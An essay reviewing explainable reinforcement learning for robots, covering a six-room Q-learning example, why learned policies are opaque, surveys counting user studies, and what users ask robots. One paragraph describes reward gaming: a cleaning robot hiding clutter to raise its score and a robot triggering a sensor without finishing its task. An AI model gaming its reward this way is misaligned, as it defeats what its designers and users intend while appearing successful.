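# Explaining robots trained by reinforcement learning to the people who use them

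## Why a robot trained by reinforcement learning is opaque to its users

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines trained by trial and error understandable to people. For a robot, those people include its users: anyone who works with it, supervises it, teaches it or lives near it and did not build it. Users can watch what the robot does, but it is harder for them to learn why, because no programmer wrote its behaviour down as rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, but few researchers have tried their explanations on users.

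### Learning to cross six rooms

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot on a task small enough to follow by hand. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. It can take either of two symmetric routes, each through two other rooms. Each of those rooms also has an exit that takes the robot off the floor and ends the attempt.

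The robot's *state* is the room it is in. In every state it has three possible *actions*: go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay put. The *reward* is a score that the designers assign to outcomes, here +1 for reaching room 5 and −1 for leaving the floor. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, which here means choosing an action for each room. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

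Most actions bring no immediate reward, so the robot needs a way to credit early moves for later success. For each action in each state, it stores a *Q-value*, which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less, which is called *discounting*. Cruz and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.9 per step. If the robot makes no mistakes, going through the final door has a Q-value of 1, the door before it 0.9, and the first door 0.81.

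The robot does not know these numbers at the start. After each move it corrects its estimate with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ is the discount factor and α, here 0.3, sets the size of the correction. Suppose every Q-value starts at zero. The first time the robot reaches the table, the last door's value rises to 0.3. On a second trip by the same route, the door before it rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.081, and the last door goes up to 0.51. Only on the third trip does the first door gain anything. After 300 attempts the values in room 0 had settled above 0.6. That is short of 0.81, presumably because the robot still chose its doors with some randomness.

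Six rooms times three actions makes eighteen numbers, and an engineer could print this robot's whole education on an index card. A user would still get little from the card. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a robot explaining that it went left because the Q-value of going left was −0.181. That may well be the highest value available, but the figure is in units of reward, and it means nothing to someone who has never heard of a reward function. (They propose converting Q-values into chances of success.)

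### Where the opacity comes from

A table of Q-values is no longer possible once the robot has a camera. Cruz and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to sort six objects using colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture contains 12,288 numbers, and no table could hold a row for every picture the camera might take. A neural network replaces the table and computes a Q-value for each of four actions from the picture, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Nobody can identify the weight that stands for "pick up the cube". Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explaining each parameter and then scaling up to the whole network is intractable, so even experts cannot say which features of the input the network relies on.

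Telling users what a robot is rewarded for, instead of explaining its weights, may let them predict what it will achieve but not how it will move. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example they borrow from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport cannot predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. That is enough for the passenger, but not much use to a pedestrian at the next junction. A person sharing a kitchen with a robot is often in the pedestrian's position and needs to know what the robot will do next.

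The six rooms are a small example of this gap. The reward is the same for both routes, so a user cannot tell from it which door the robot will take. After 50 attempts in one experiment, the estimated chance of success from room 0 was about 70% through the right door and 48% through the left. In another experiment, where moves sometimes went astray, it was 51% for the right and 69% for the left. Cruz and colleagues attribute the switch to which route the robot happened to explore first, not to the stray moves. They offer this as an interpretation, and it is slightly puzzling that the preference did not average out, since their plots average over 20 trained robots.

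Rewards also mislead people who read them as statements of intent. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a cleaning robot whose designers want a tidy house but score the robot on visible clutter. The robot could raise its score by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the similar case of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. A user told "it is rewarded for tidying" would be less prepared for either robot's behavior than a user told nothing.

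Sometimes the reward is itself a trained network, and reading it accurately may not help either. Michaud and colleagues trained one in a grid world, a toy environment of squares, where an agent should score 1 for covering a goal block. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise, so its outputs were badly wrong when a second goal block was added. Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. An auditor who had read the network correctly would have predicted that they would fail.

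People also attribute goals to a robot that its reward doesn't include. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 online participants videos of two simulated robots in training, one cleaning a room laid out as a grid and the other an arm pushing a box of medication across a table. The briefing described the reward structure, which gave the arm points for closing the distance to the target and a large bonus for delivery. Participants still credited the arm with aims such as placing the box "safely" for the patient. The questionnaire asked directly what goals the robot had, so the result probably overstates how often people attribute such goals unprompted. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive test of whether someone has understood a reward.

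A robot's actions are also hard to explain because they depend on one another over time, whereas a program that labels photographs makes a separate decision about each photograph. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an explanation will usually have to cover a group of related actions, for example "I did A, B and C to avoid a penalty for Z". In the six rooms, going through the first door earns nothing and makes sense only because of the table two rooms further on. By the end of training, standing still in room 0 had a value close to that of going through either door, because the robot could always move on the next turn. An observer who saw it pause would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it was working properly. Wells and Bednarz add that the robot usually learns from its own attempts rather than from examples labelled by people,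 so there are no human reasons to draw on for an explanation.

The navigation robot chooses among three actions, so a user who asks "why left and not right?" can be answered by comparing two Q-values. A robot arm, however, moves its joints by continuously varying amounts. Qing and colleagues explain that methods that rank actions by Q-value alone are restricted to short lists of discrete actions. For continuous movement, engineers use methods that train the policy directly, which is how the arm in Hilpert and colleagues' videos learned. A user might reasonably ask why the arm pushed the box with this force rather than another, but there are infinitely many other forces, and someone has to decide which one the user had in mind.

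All of this assumes a fixed policy, but the policy changes during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a standard algorithm playing Atari video games, the top-ranked action changed in roughly 10% of all states after a single update of the weights. The network uses the same weights for every state, so a correction meant for one state also affects others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes these side effects on states outside the batch of examples used for the update. Both results concern learning algorithms in general, not robots in particular. Still, an explanation can go out of date as the policy changes. In the six rooms, "I went right because that gave the best chance of success" was accurate at attempt 50 but not by attempt 300, when the doors were about equal. A robot whose training has ended, and whose weights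 no longer change, does not have this problem.

### The user's black box and the engineer's

A system is a black box to a person who can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends on the person. Wells and Bednarz describe the workings of neural networks as a complete mystery to lay people and as difficult even for data scientists, who know the architecture and the mathematics but struggle to interpret the network's inner state.

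The engineer has the reward code and the training logs, and can put the robot back in the same state, change one input and run it again, but she lacks a way to summarise millions of numbers. The user typically has none of this and can only watch the robot move. The eighteen-number robot is therefore a black box to its users, though not to its engineers. A tool can also help engineers understand a robot without helping its users. Wells and Bednarz mention DQNViz, a program for visualising how an agent learned an Atari game, which its makers had tried only on deep learning experts who had helped to build it. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) report a similar bias in robotics in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, writing that earlier work had mostly produced technical explanations that suit practitioners better than end-users.

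### What current robots add

Few of the newest general-purpose robots learn by reinforcement alone. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys systems built on a model that is first trained on images and text from the internet, then trained further, mainly on recordings of people operating robots, to output movements. Reinforcement learning may come last, as in a procedure called RECAP, which trains the policy on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. Engineers applied RECAP to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Smaller systems also combine methods. The assistive robot in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani,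 Li and colleagues, 2026) learned first by imitation, because learning from a simple reward with limited data was too hard, and then by reinforcement.

These robots have most of the opacity described above, usually in a worse form. Most recent models in Kadam and Parsa's survey have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Many output a *chunk* of several future movements at once, and one well-known model controls its robot up to 50 times a second, so a user has no obvious single action to ask about. The reward explains even less of the behaviour than before, since part of it comes from whoever gave the demonstrations. RECAP also lets the policy change after the robot is deployed. Kadam and Parsa list it as an offline method, so a user would probably see the change in a new version rather than gradually during use.

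One real improvement is that some of these models produce something readable before a movement, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn over the camera image. Of the 22 models that Kadam and Parsa compare closely, ten predict something besides actions, though for some of them it is an image or other data rather than text. A user who reads "pick up the cup" learns the robot's immediate aim, but can't see how the network turns that aim into motion or why the robot chose the cup.

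### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Qing and colleagues found no consensus on what explainable reinforcement learning is, and Wells and Bednarz note that "explainability" can mean anything from a description of a decision to a system that keeps logs.

An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why the robot behaves as it does. An *action explanation* gives the reason the robot took, or did not take, one particular action. A *policy explanation* describes how the robot behaves across many situations. A policy is *interpretable* if a person can read it and follow how it gets from inputs to outputs, as with a short list of rules. *Transparency* is a broader term for how much of the robot's workings and plans a person can see, whether because the policy is readable or because the robot displays what it is about to do. When Saulières writes of behaviour that is "transparent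 by design", he means interpretable policies.

An interpretable policy serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is accurate, although it may be too long or too technical for the reader. Engineers can also leave the policy as a black box and produce a *post-hoc* explanation after training, which may be clear but wrong about the policy.

Two of the definitions of explainability that Qing and colleagues collect differ in a similar way. One measures how well people understand a decision, and the other measures how consistently they can predict the result. Someone who has noticed that a robot always turns left can predict its next turn without understanding why it makes it. The airport passenger understands the trip but couldn't predict a given turn.

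### Three meanings of "tested in simulation"

Researchers often report that they tested an explanation in simulation, and the phrase covers three quite different situations.

An evaluation of a robot's explanations may involve no people. Cruz and colleagues calculated the six-room robot's chance of success in three ways and compared the results by correlation and average error. Such an *evaluation without participants* can show that an estimate requiring fewer resources agrees with one requiring more, but not that anyone finds "a 70% chance of reaching the table" helpful. On that question, Cruz and colleagues had only a proof of concept with a physical robot and a single user.

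In some studies, people take part but the robot is simulated. This is one form of *screen study*, in which participants judge or use explanations of a robot seen in images, video or simulation. Hilpert and colleagues' experiment was a screen study that used videos. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned the policies of a taxi robot on a four-by-three grid and a robot that could ride a skateboard on a six-by-five grid, then predicted the robots' actions in layouts they had not seen. The human answers in such studies are real data, but each robot in this one was a marker moving between squares and could not bump into anybody.

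Or it may mean only that the policy was trained in a simulator. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues, for example, trained their assistive robot with a simulated user, which was itself a neural network. Explanations of a robot trained this way could still be tested in any kind of study, including a *physical-robot study*, in which participants share a space with the real machine.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that tells people which part of a task it has misunderstood, so that they can give it a better demonstration. Simulation experiments first tested whether these targeted demonstrations improve what the robot learns. Simulations couldn't show whether real users can act on what the robot tells them, so a second study had people work with a real Franka robot arm. The robot's explanation always named the right feature in those sessions, so the study tested how people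 use a correct explanation but not what they would do with a mistaken one.

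## How few explanations have been tested on users, and why

Studies like the one with the Franka arm, in which people work beside a robot and use its explanations, are rare. Several teams have collected papers on explanation methods and counted how many report a test with people. The share ranges from none to 59%, largely because the teams collected different papers in different ways.

### Counts in explainable reinforcement learning

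Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers published between 2017 and 2019, and 17 of them reported no test with users. To find the papers, they searched four digital libraries for "reinforcement learning" paired with terms such as "explainable", "black box" and "human in the loop". The searches returned 520 results, or 404 without duplicates. They kept 69 after reading titles and abstracts, and 20 after reading the full papers. Many of the papers excluded at the last stage mentioned reinforcement learning only in passing, or used it to explain some other kind of system. They found the other five papers through citations.

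Wells and Bednarz name nine papers that did involve people, although subtracting the 17 without user tests from the total of 25 leaves eight, so one was presumably a borderline case. One team consulted three experts. Two teams recruited students, 40 and 31 respectively. Three teams paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and got between 60 and 191 people per study. The other three papers left out basic facts, such as how many people took part or whether they knew anything about machine learning.

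In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), 12 of 49 papers include user studies. (The later survey by Saulières has the same main title.) Together the two reviews suggest that between a quarter and a third of papers on explainable reinforcement learning include user studies. Their samples probably overlap, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

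Studies that involve people don't always test whether those people understand the robot or program. Milani and colleagues complain that some studies establish only that people believe an explanation is useful. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a survey of 100 participants, reports that only a few papers ask users questions with objectively right answers, though the number is growing. Gyevnar and Towers write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that work in the field "routinely does not consult humans". The share of papers that tested whether anyone understood the robot or program must therefore be smaller than a quarter.

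### Is it really fewer than 1%?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers explainable AI in general. It begins with smaller reviews by other teams. Miller and colleagues checked 23 papers from a 2017 workshop and found no tests with people. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated its method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

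Suh and colleagues wanted to know what share of the whole literature had tested explanations on people. They spent three months with a librarian designing searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. The first search looked for titles and abstracts in which a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" stood next to "AI" or "machine learning", or which used the abbreviation XAI. It found 18,254 papers. A second search kept only the 253 that also mentioned people testing something or giving feedback. Three people scored each of these. They discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested their method on people and 109 had not. The 128 are 0.7% of the papers the first search found. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126, which also rounds to 0.7%.) Suh told the laboratory that she had expected 40%, or maybe 30% if she was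 feeling pessimistic.

The calculation is weakest in its treatment of the 18,001 papers that the second search rejected. The team did not score these papers, and the calculation counts them all as untested. The search accepted a paper only if its title or abstract contained "human", "user" or a close variant just before one of seven words: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. "Study" is not among the seven, so a paper whose abstract mentioned a user study with 120 participants would have been rejected unless the abstract also contained one of the listed combinations. The search would also have rejected any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues write that of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight offer evidence from people, but nobody can know that without opening the papers.

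The total of 18,254 may also be too large, because it includes papers that use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues accept that these papers probably don't need broad testing with users, but think they are a small minority.

In the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, and judged most of them methodologically weak. Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% is therefore probably too low. The share would be 3.3% if all 607 papers were among the 18,254, but some may not be, because the two teams collected their papers separately.

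Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. An error of that size would more than account for the 607, but not for the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found, which is nearly thirty times 0.7%. Some of this difference may be real, because authors at leading conferences may test their methods more often than the average author in Scopus. Still, Nauta and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz, and Milani and colleagues each reviewed a manageable number of papers and found user tests in a fifth to a third of them, while the search that sorted papers by their titles and abstracts found them in fewer than one in a hundred. For reinforcement learning, a quarter is a much better estimate than 0.7%, though it still means that most methods are untested.

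Suh and colleagues also found that 46% of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback contained no test with people. This figure requires no assumption about unread papers, but it probably overstates how often a promised test was missing. Some researchers had only trained a system on data from people or compared its output with human labels, and a phrase like "human feedback" could refer to either.

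### Learned policies, robots and lay people

In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) selected 62 papers out of 303 on robots and software agents that explain their behaviour. Of these, 59% reported a user study, 32% reported no evaluation, and 9% reported a computed evaluation. About half of the application scenarios involved robots collaborating with people or navigating. On these figures, researchers test explanations on people about twice as often in work on explainable agents and robots as in work on explainable reinforcement learning.

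Few of these machines seem to have learned their behaviour, though. Nine papers used a belief–desire–intention architecture, in which programmers write out the agent's goals and beliefs, so an explanation can quote them. Only three used neural networks. Six used Markov decision processes, the framework of states, actions and rewards that underlies reinforcement learning, or a variant for robots that cannot observe everything relevant. Even those six may not have involved learning, because an engineer who can write down the whole model can compute a policy from it without trial and error. Some of the other papers may have used learned policies, since 22 did not state their method and 18 devised their own.

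This is partly because Anjomshoae and colleagues excluded work on interpreting machine learning and included learning systems only if they were goal-driven agents or robots. But Han, Allspaw and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, a survey centred on physical robots. Most of the earlier explanation work they reviewed concerned systems based on rules and logic.

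By contrast, all 25 papers in Wells and Bednarz's sample concern reinforcement learning, but only four came from robotics. Sixteen used video games and five used simple grid worlds. Going by their descriptions, two papers come closest to combining a learned policy, a robot and lay participants. In one, a scout robot in an online 3D world advised its human teammates on matters such as whether to put on armour. In the other, 191 Mechanical Turk workers looked at examples of an autonomous car's driving and then picked the path they thought it would take next. Nobody shared a physical space with either machine, and the scout study is one of the three for which it is unclear who took part. A third candidate appeared at a human-robot interaction conference, but its experiment used a Sudoku-style game, and the agent explained the player's mistakes instead of its own choices.

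Research on robots that learn from people comes closer to testing explanations on users. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways for such a robot to show its teacher what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues point out that the designers of these methods mostly wanted the robot to learn efficiently, so what it reveals to the teacher is often a side effect. For example, a robot arm that is unsure where to put a chair leg might demonstrate two motions and ask which one the person prefers, and the person can infer from the options what the robot does not yet know. In the review's own user study, participants taught a physical arm by guiding it with their hands while it signalled what it had learned, and the results supported the idea that this feedback improves the interaction. Because the arm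 learned from demonstrations, however, participants already had a fair idea of what it was supposed to do.

### Why so few

The best-documented reason is a belief that some explanations need no test. Suh and colleagues encountered it repeatedly while scoring papers. Some authors claimed that their system was explainable by design and so needed no experiments with people. Others treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language. Suh and colleagues do not report how many of the 109 untested papers contained such arguments.

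The same belief appears in reinforcement learning. Qing and colleagues describe a form of assessment that uses only outputs such as the agent's actions and rewards, "thereby eliminating the need for human feedback". (They call this "objective" assessment, a word that other researchers use for scores based on what participants do.) They also list assessments that use people, but their wording makes participants sound like an inconvenience.

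Much of the work in this field is open to this mistake. Saulières lists 54 papers that learn a policy in some structured form, such as rules or a decision tree, and another 34 that train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original policy so that people can read it. Together these make up about a third of the papers in his survey, although interpretability was not the goal of at least eight of them. One of the 34 describes a method for turning a policy for a racing game into "human readable source code". When Wells and Bednarz reviewed it, nobody had tested how well people could read the code. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which even domain experts who had helped to craft methods were vastly overconfident in their understanding of them.

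There is also good evidence that many methods are meant for developers. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) presents LangXRL, an explanation system tested on automated driving and on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its user study tested how well the system helps developers to spot abnormal behaviour, find a model's limitations and build appropriate trust between end users and the model, so even the goal that mentions end users was a developer's goal. Wells and Bednarz found that most of the papers with user studies offered explanations suited only to experts. In robotics, by contrast, debugging was a motive in only three of Anjomshoae and colleagues' 62 papers, while more than 20 gave trust as a reason for explaining. A tool for developers should also be tested on developers, so the focus on developers explains the lack of lay participants better than the lack of any participants.

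The use of games as benchmarks hardly explains why so few studies have users, although it is often blamed too. Six of the nine papers with participants used a game, including Pac-Man, Frogger and StarCraft II, and a game is easy to show to hundreds of strangers over the internet. Games do dominate Wells and Bednarz's sample, which they attribute to DeepMind's success with Atari games, and this preference explains why so few of the studies have robots.

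Another proposed reason is that researchers in different subfields do not talk to each other enough. According to Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, the division into explainable planning, explainable reinforcement learning and explainable robotics has driven progress within each subfield but hindered the transfer of methods between them. Their example is *model reconciliation*, in which an explanation corrects the user's mistaken picture of the task or the robot. Researchers developed it for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions from an explicit model of the task. It would be just as relevant to reinforcement learning, but very little work has applied it there.

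Habibian and colleagues describe a similar split. Researchers who explain what a robot has learned seldom consider the physical interface that will convey the explanation, and interface designers seldom have robot learning in mind. The split is therefore well supported by specialists' judgement, though not by counts. It is harder to establish that the split causes the shortage of user tests. The difference between 59% in one literature and about a quarter in the other fits the idea, but the reviewers chose their papers by different rules. Suh and colleagues leave open whether papers with human tests cluster at human-centred conferences, and counting those papers by conference would help.

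It is mostly conjecture that few explanations have been tested on users because studies with real robots take too many resources. Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that some teams may have evaluated their explanations by computation because they lacked time and available subjects, and this suggestion covers only 9% of the papers. Suh and colleagues mention that experts are hard to assemble, which may be why some evaluations had only two or three of them. Neither team measured the resources that studies require. Robot papers also seem to include user studies more often than game papers do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of resources were the main obstacle. But a user study about a robot does not always require the physical robot, so a lack of resources could still be limiting the studies in which people and robots share a room.

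Another plausible conjecture is that few explanations were tested on users because there were too few learned robots to study. In 2018, researchers would probably have had trouble finding families who lived with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The prevalence of rule-based systems in the robotics reviews is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others. If it is right, studies should become more common as robots like the laundry-folding ones trained with RECAP reach ordinary users.

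Reasons specific to robots or reinforcement learning cannot fully explain the lack of user testing. When Suh's team presented their results, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security said the same lack of validation is common in their fields. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also reports that a disability studies researcher had seen developers test their tools on blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people.

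### Tests that go by other names

A roboticist could fairly object that most of these counts miss relevant research, because people have studied for years how robots make themselves understood, often without calling it explainable AI. Baier and colleagues count several kinds of movement as such communication: *legible* motion, which reveals the robot's goal to an observer; *predictable* motion, which follows the course an observer expects; and motion that shows what the robot cannot do. Han and colleagues add eye gaze. They also note that nearly half of the systems in Anjomshoae and colleagues' review gave explanations as text, which is of limited use on a robot without a screen.

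Keyword searches miss much of this work. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) attributes the many terms in use partly to social cues that only a machine with a body can use, and partly to authors who use the same words in different ways. Its own keywords include "legibility", "intelligibility" and "expressive behaviour". The title of a well-known 2013 paper, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, would match neither of Suh and colleagues' searches. Even Anjomshoae and colleagues, who searched for work on robots, left out *explicable* robots, which avoid the need for explanations by behaving as people expect.

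Research on robot teaching adds more cases. Habibian and colleagues describe a lower-limb exoskeleton that learns how its wearer prefers to walk. The wearer tries a set of gaits chosen by the robot, which then uses the wearer's feedback to choose the next set. Wearers can physically feel the robot learning, which is more direct contact than a screen-based study offers, but a count of explanation methods would probably leave this paper out.

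Roboticists do study users, as the objection says, but that research helps with only part of the problem of explaining robots trained by reinforcement learning. Its findings about people should often apply to these robots too. If observers can tell from the path of a robot's arm which cup it is reaching for, they can probably do so whatever program controls the arm. But they may still not know why it is reaching for that cup, and Han and colleagues argue that understanding why a behaviour occurred can improve people's predictions, especially when the behaviour is opaque.

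Findings about planners carry over less well to learned policies, because a planner has an explicit model of the task, and researchers can check an explanation against it before showing it to anyone. With a learned policy, researchers must first extract an explanation from the network, and it may be false, so participants could understand it perfectly and still be misled about the robot. Baier and colleagues maintain that no explanation method they reviewed is, in principle, confined to one subfield. Methods that have worked for planners are therefore reasonable candidates for learned policies, but researchers would still have to repeat the tests on robots that use such policies.

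## Deciding what a user needs to know

An explanation that helps one user can be useless to another, because they face different decisions. Designers therefore have to identify the user, the decision that user faces, and the information that could change it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to put a vase on a shelf. If the robot nearly always succeeds, its owner can leave the room. If it often fails, she might watch it closely, teach it more or keep it away from the vase. If she also knows that it tends to drop things, she can stand ready to catch the vase. None of this information explains why the robot behaves as it does.

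### Four users of one robot

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a wheeled robot picks screws out of a bin and puts them in a tray while a person works nearby. Four people might need to know something about a robot like this.

A bystander crossing the room has to decide whether to keep walking, so she needs to know within about a second, without asking, where the robot will go next. For a similar case, a robot working in a forest, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) suggests lights and sounds to alert people nearby.

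A supervisor who can stop the robot has to decide when to step in and which jobs to leave to it. She needs to know how often it fails, what a developing failure looks like, and how much damage it could do.

A co-worker depends on the robot for the next part. When the robot fails to pick up a screw, the bin may be out of reach or something may be blocking the camera. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that the co-worker should move the bin in the first case and clear the view in the second, so the co-worker needs to know the cause. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied messages between human teammates in a simulated emergency. Most of the messages that concerned explanations asked for clarification of a decision or action. People may expect less of a robot than of a human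 teammate.

A person teaching the robot has to choose the next demonstration or correction, so she needs to know what the policy has got wrong. The Franka arm described earlier showed its teachers this. Of the four people, only the teacher is making a decision about the policy itself.

One person can be all four in an afternoon, so the decision is a better guide than the job title.

### What people ask household robots

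In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five videos and read two short texts, from a pool of 15 videos and seven texts. The videos, taken from public demonstrations and averaging about 35 seconds, showed robots doing chores such as folding shirts, frying shrimp and feeding a cat. Some of the robots ran learned policies and others were controlled remotely. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a mishap such as a broken plate. Participants wrote down what they would want to ask and rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

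One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person categorised 96 of them independently and agreed on 79%. Wachowiak and colleagues stress that each category requires different data from the robot, but they do not ask which answers a learned policy would contain. A rough sorting along those lines looks like this, though several categories could go in more than one row:

| Where the answer would come from | Categories and their share of questions | Example |
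|---|---|---|
| A record of actions, times and sensor readings | Details of what the robot did (21.4%), state of the surroundings (8.1%), time (6.5%) | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Tests of the robot's performance | Abilities (12.6%), how well the task went (10.7%) | "Can you do that faster?" |
| The policy, if someone can extract the answer | Why (9.8%), how it knew (6.4%), potential problems (6.1%), how it decided (5.4%), future actions (4.3%) | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
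| The manual, or nowhere | Mental states (6.2%), technical details (2.7%) | "Did you enjoy the task?" |

At most about a third of the questions concern the policy. A policy gives the robot's next action, but no plan beyond it. An engineer could give the policy an image of a dropped shirt to see the robot's first movement, but would need a simulator or a real shirt to see the rest. Q-values would not help much either, because a Q-value is a total of expected reward and doesn't show which events are expected to produce it.

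A robot that could explain its policy perfectly but kept no record of its actions would therefore be unable to answer the most common kind of question. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model used to answer users' questions may make up the answers if it lacks the right data.

Participants rated questions about potential problems most important, with an average of 4.01. These included what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure that it was acting correctly. Why-questions, which explainable AI researchers study most, averaged 3.58, and only questions about mental states scored lower. The gap is modest, and participants rated only questions they had thought of themselves, but the result still suggests that researchers' priorities differ from those of users.

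The situation also affects what people ask. Questions about what the robot had done made up 36% of those prompted by texts and 16% of those prompted by videos. Wachowiak and colleagues compare reading the texts to being a supervisor who returns after the work is finished, and watching the videos to working jointly with the robot and asking questions along the way. Experience made less difference. Such questions made up 23% of those from novices and 16% of those from more experienced participants, though only 24 people were in the experienced group.

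### What people make of a success rate

Users who ask about a robot's abilities and potential problems need facts about its performance, which engineers usually report as a success rate. Sheidlower and colleagues tested how non-experts use success rates for robot foundation models, which are models that control a robot across many tasks. The robots in the study had learned mostly by imitation, but a success rate means the same thing however a robot learned.

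The study recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 kitchen tasks with real results from published evaluations. Before each task, the participant saw a picture of the scene and some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, a prediction of how it would fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure on that similar task. The "estimates" were the recorded results for the task itself, so they were probably more accurate than a real robot's estimates would be. Participants rated their confidence in the robot and then watched it succeed or fail, with the outcome drawn at random according to the real success rate.

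Participants were more willing to let the robot do a task in their home when its success rate was higher. The estimated success rate was also the only information that significantly improved their predictions, 61.9% of which were correct. Predicting success every time would have been right about 66% of the time, the average of the 16 success rates, and predicting success only for rates above one half would have been right about 76% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because Sheidlower and colleagues never asked for a prediction outright and counted a neutral confidence rating as a prediction of failure. The study therefore doesn't show that people predict well from success rates, although they do respond to them in the right direction.

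Sheidlower and colleagues also suspect some overconfidence, because the estimated rate averaged only about 76% when participants were most confident. But only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%, so the average could hardly have been much higher.

The success rates are somewhat unreliable because many came from only five attempts. For four successes in five, a standard 95% interval puts the true rate between about 28% and 99%. Results on similar tasks can mislead even more. Three people matched tasks by the skills they required, and they paired putting a can of soup in the refrigerator with putting a bottle of tea in its door. The robot succeeded with the soup four times out of five but with the tea only once. A participant deciding about the tea could therefore see an 80% success rate for a similar task. Nineteen participants reasonably wrote that their use of such data depended on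 how similar the tasks were.

Afterwards, 79% of participants called the estimated success rate useful and 63% said the same of the expected failure. Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable with the robot, but a warning doesn't need to. When Sheidlower and colleagues asked what else would help, 23 participants mentioned how often the robot fails and in what ways, and a few wanted to know how bad a failure could be or whether the robot could recover. Others asked about its speed or wanted to watch it try repeatedly. Participants were almost evenly split on the source of the information, with 31 preferring real data and 30 preferring the robot's estimates.

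In a smaller study, 14 people stood in a university lobby and watched a real robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf and regularly fail. Their concerns were more concrete. One imagined the can landing on a ceramic tile floor at home, and others asked how much space the robot would take up.

### Action, policy or competence

A success rate with a description of typical failures is a *statement of competence*. It describes what the robot can do and how reliably, but not how it chooses its actions. It helps a user decide whether to give the robot a task. It does not help a co-worker whose robot has just stopped, because she cannot work out from an 80% success rate whether to move the bin.

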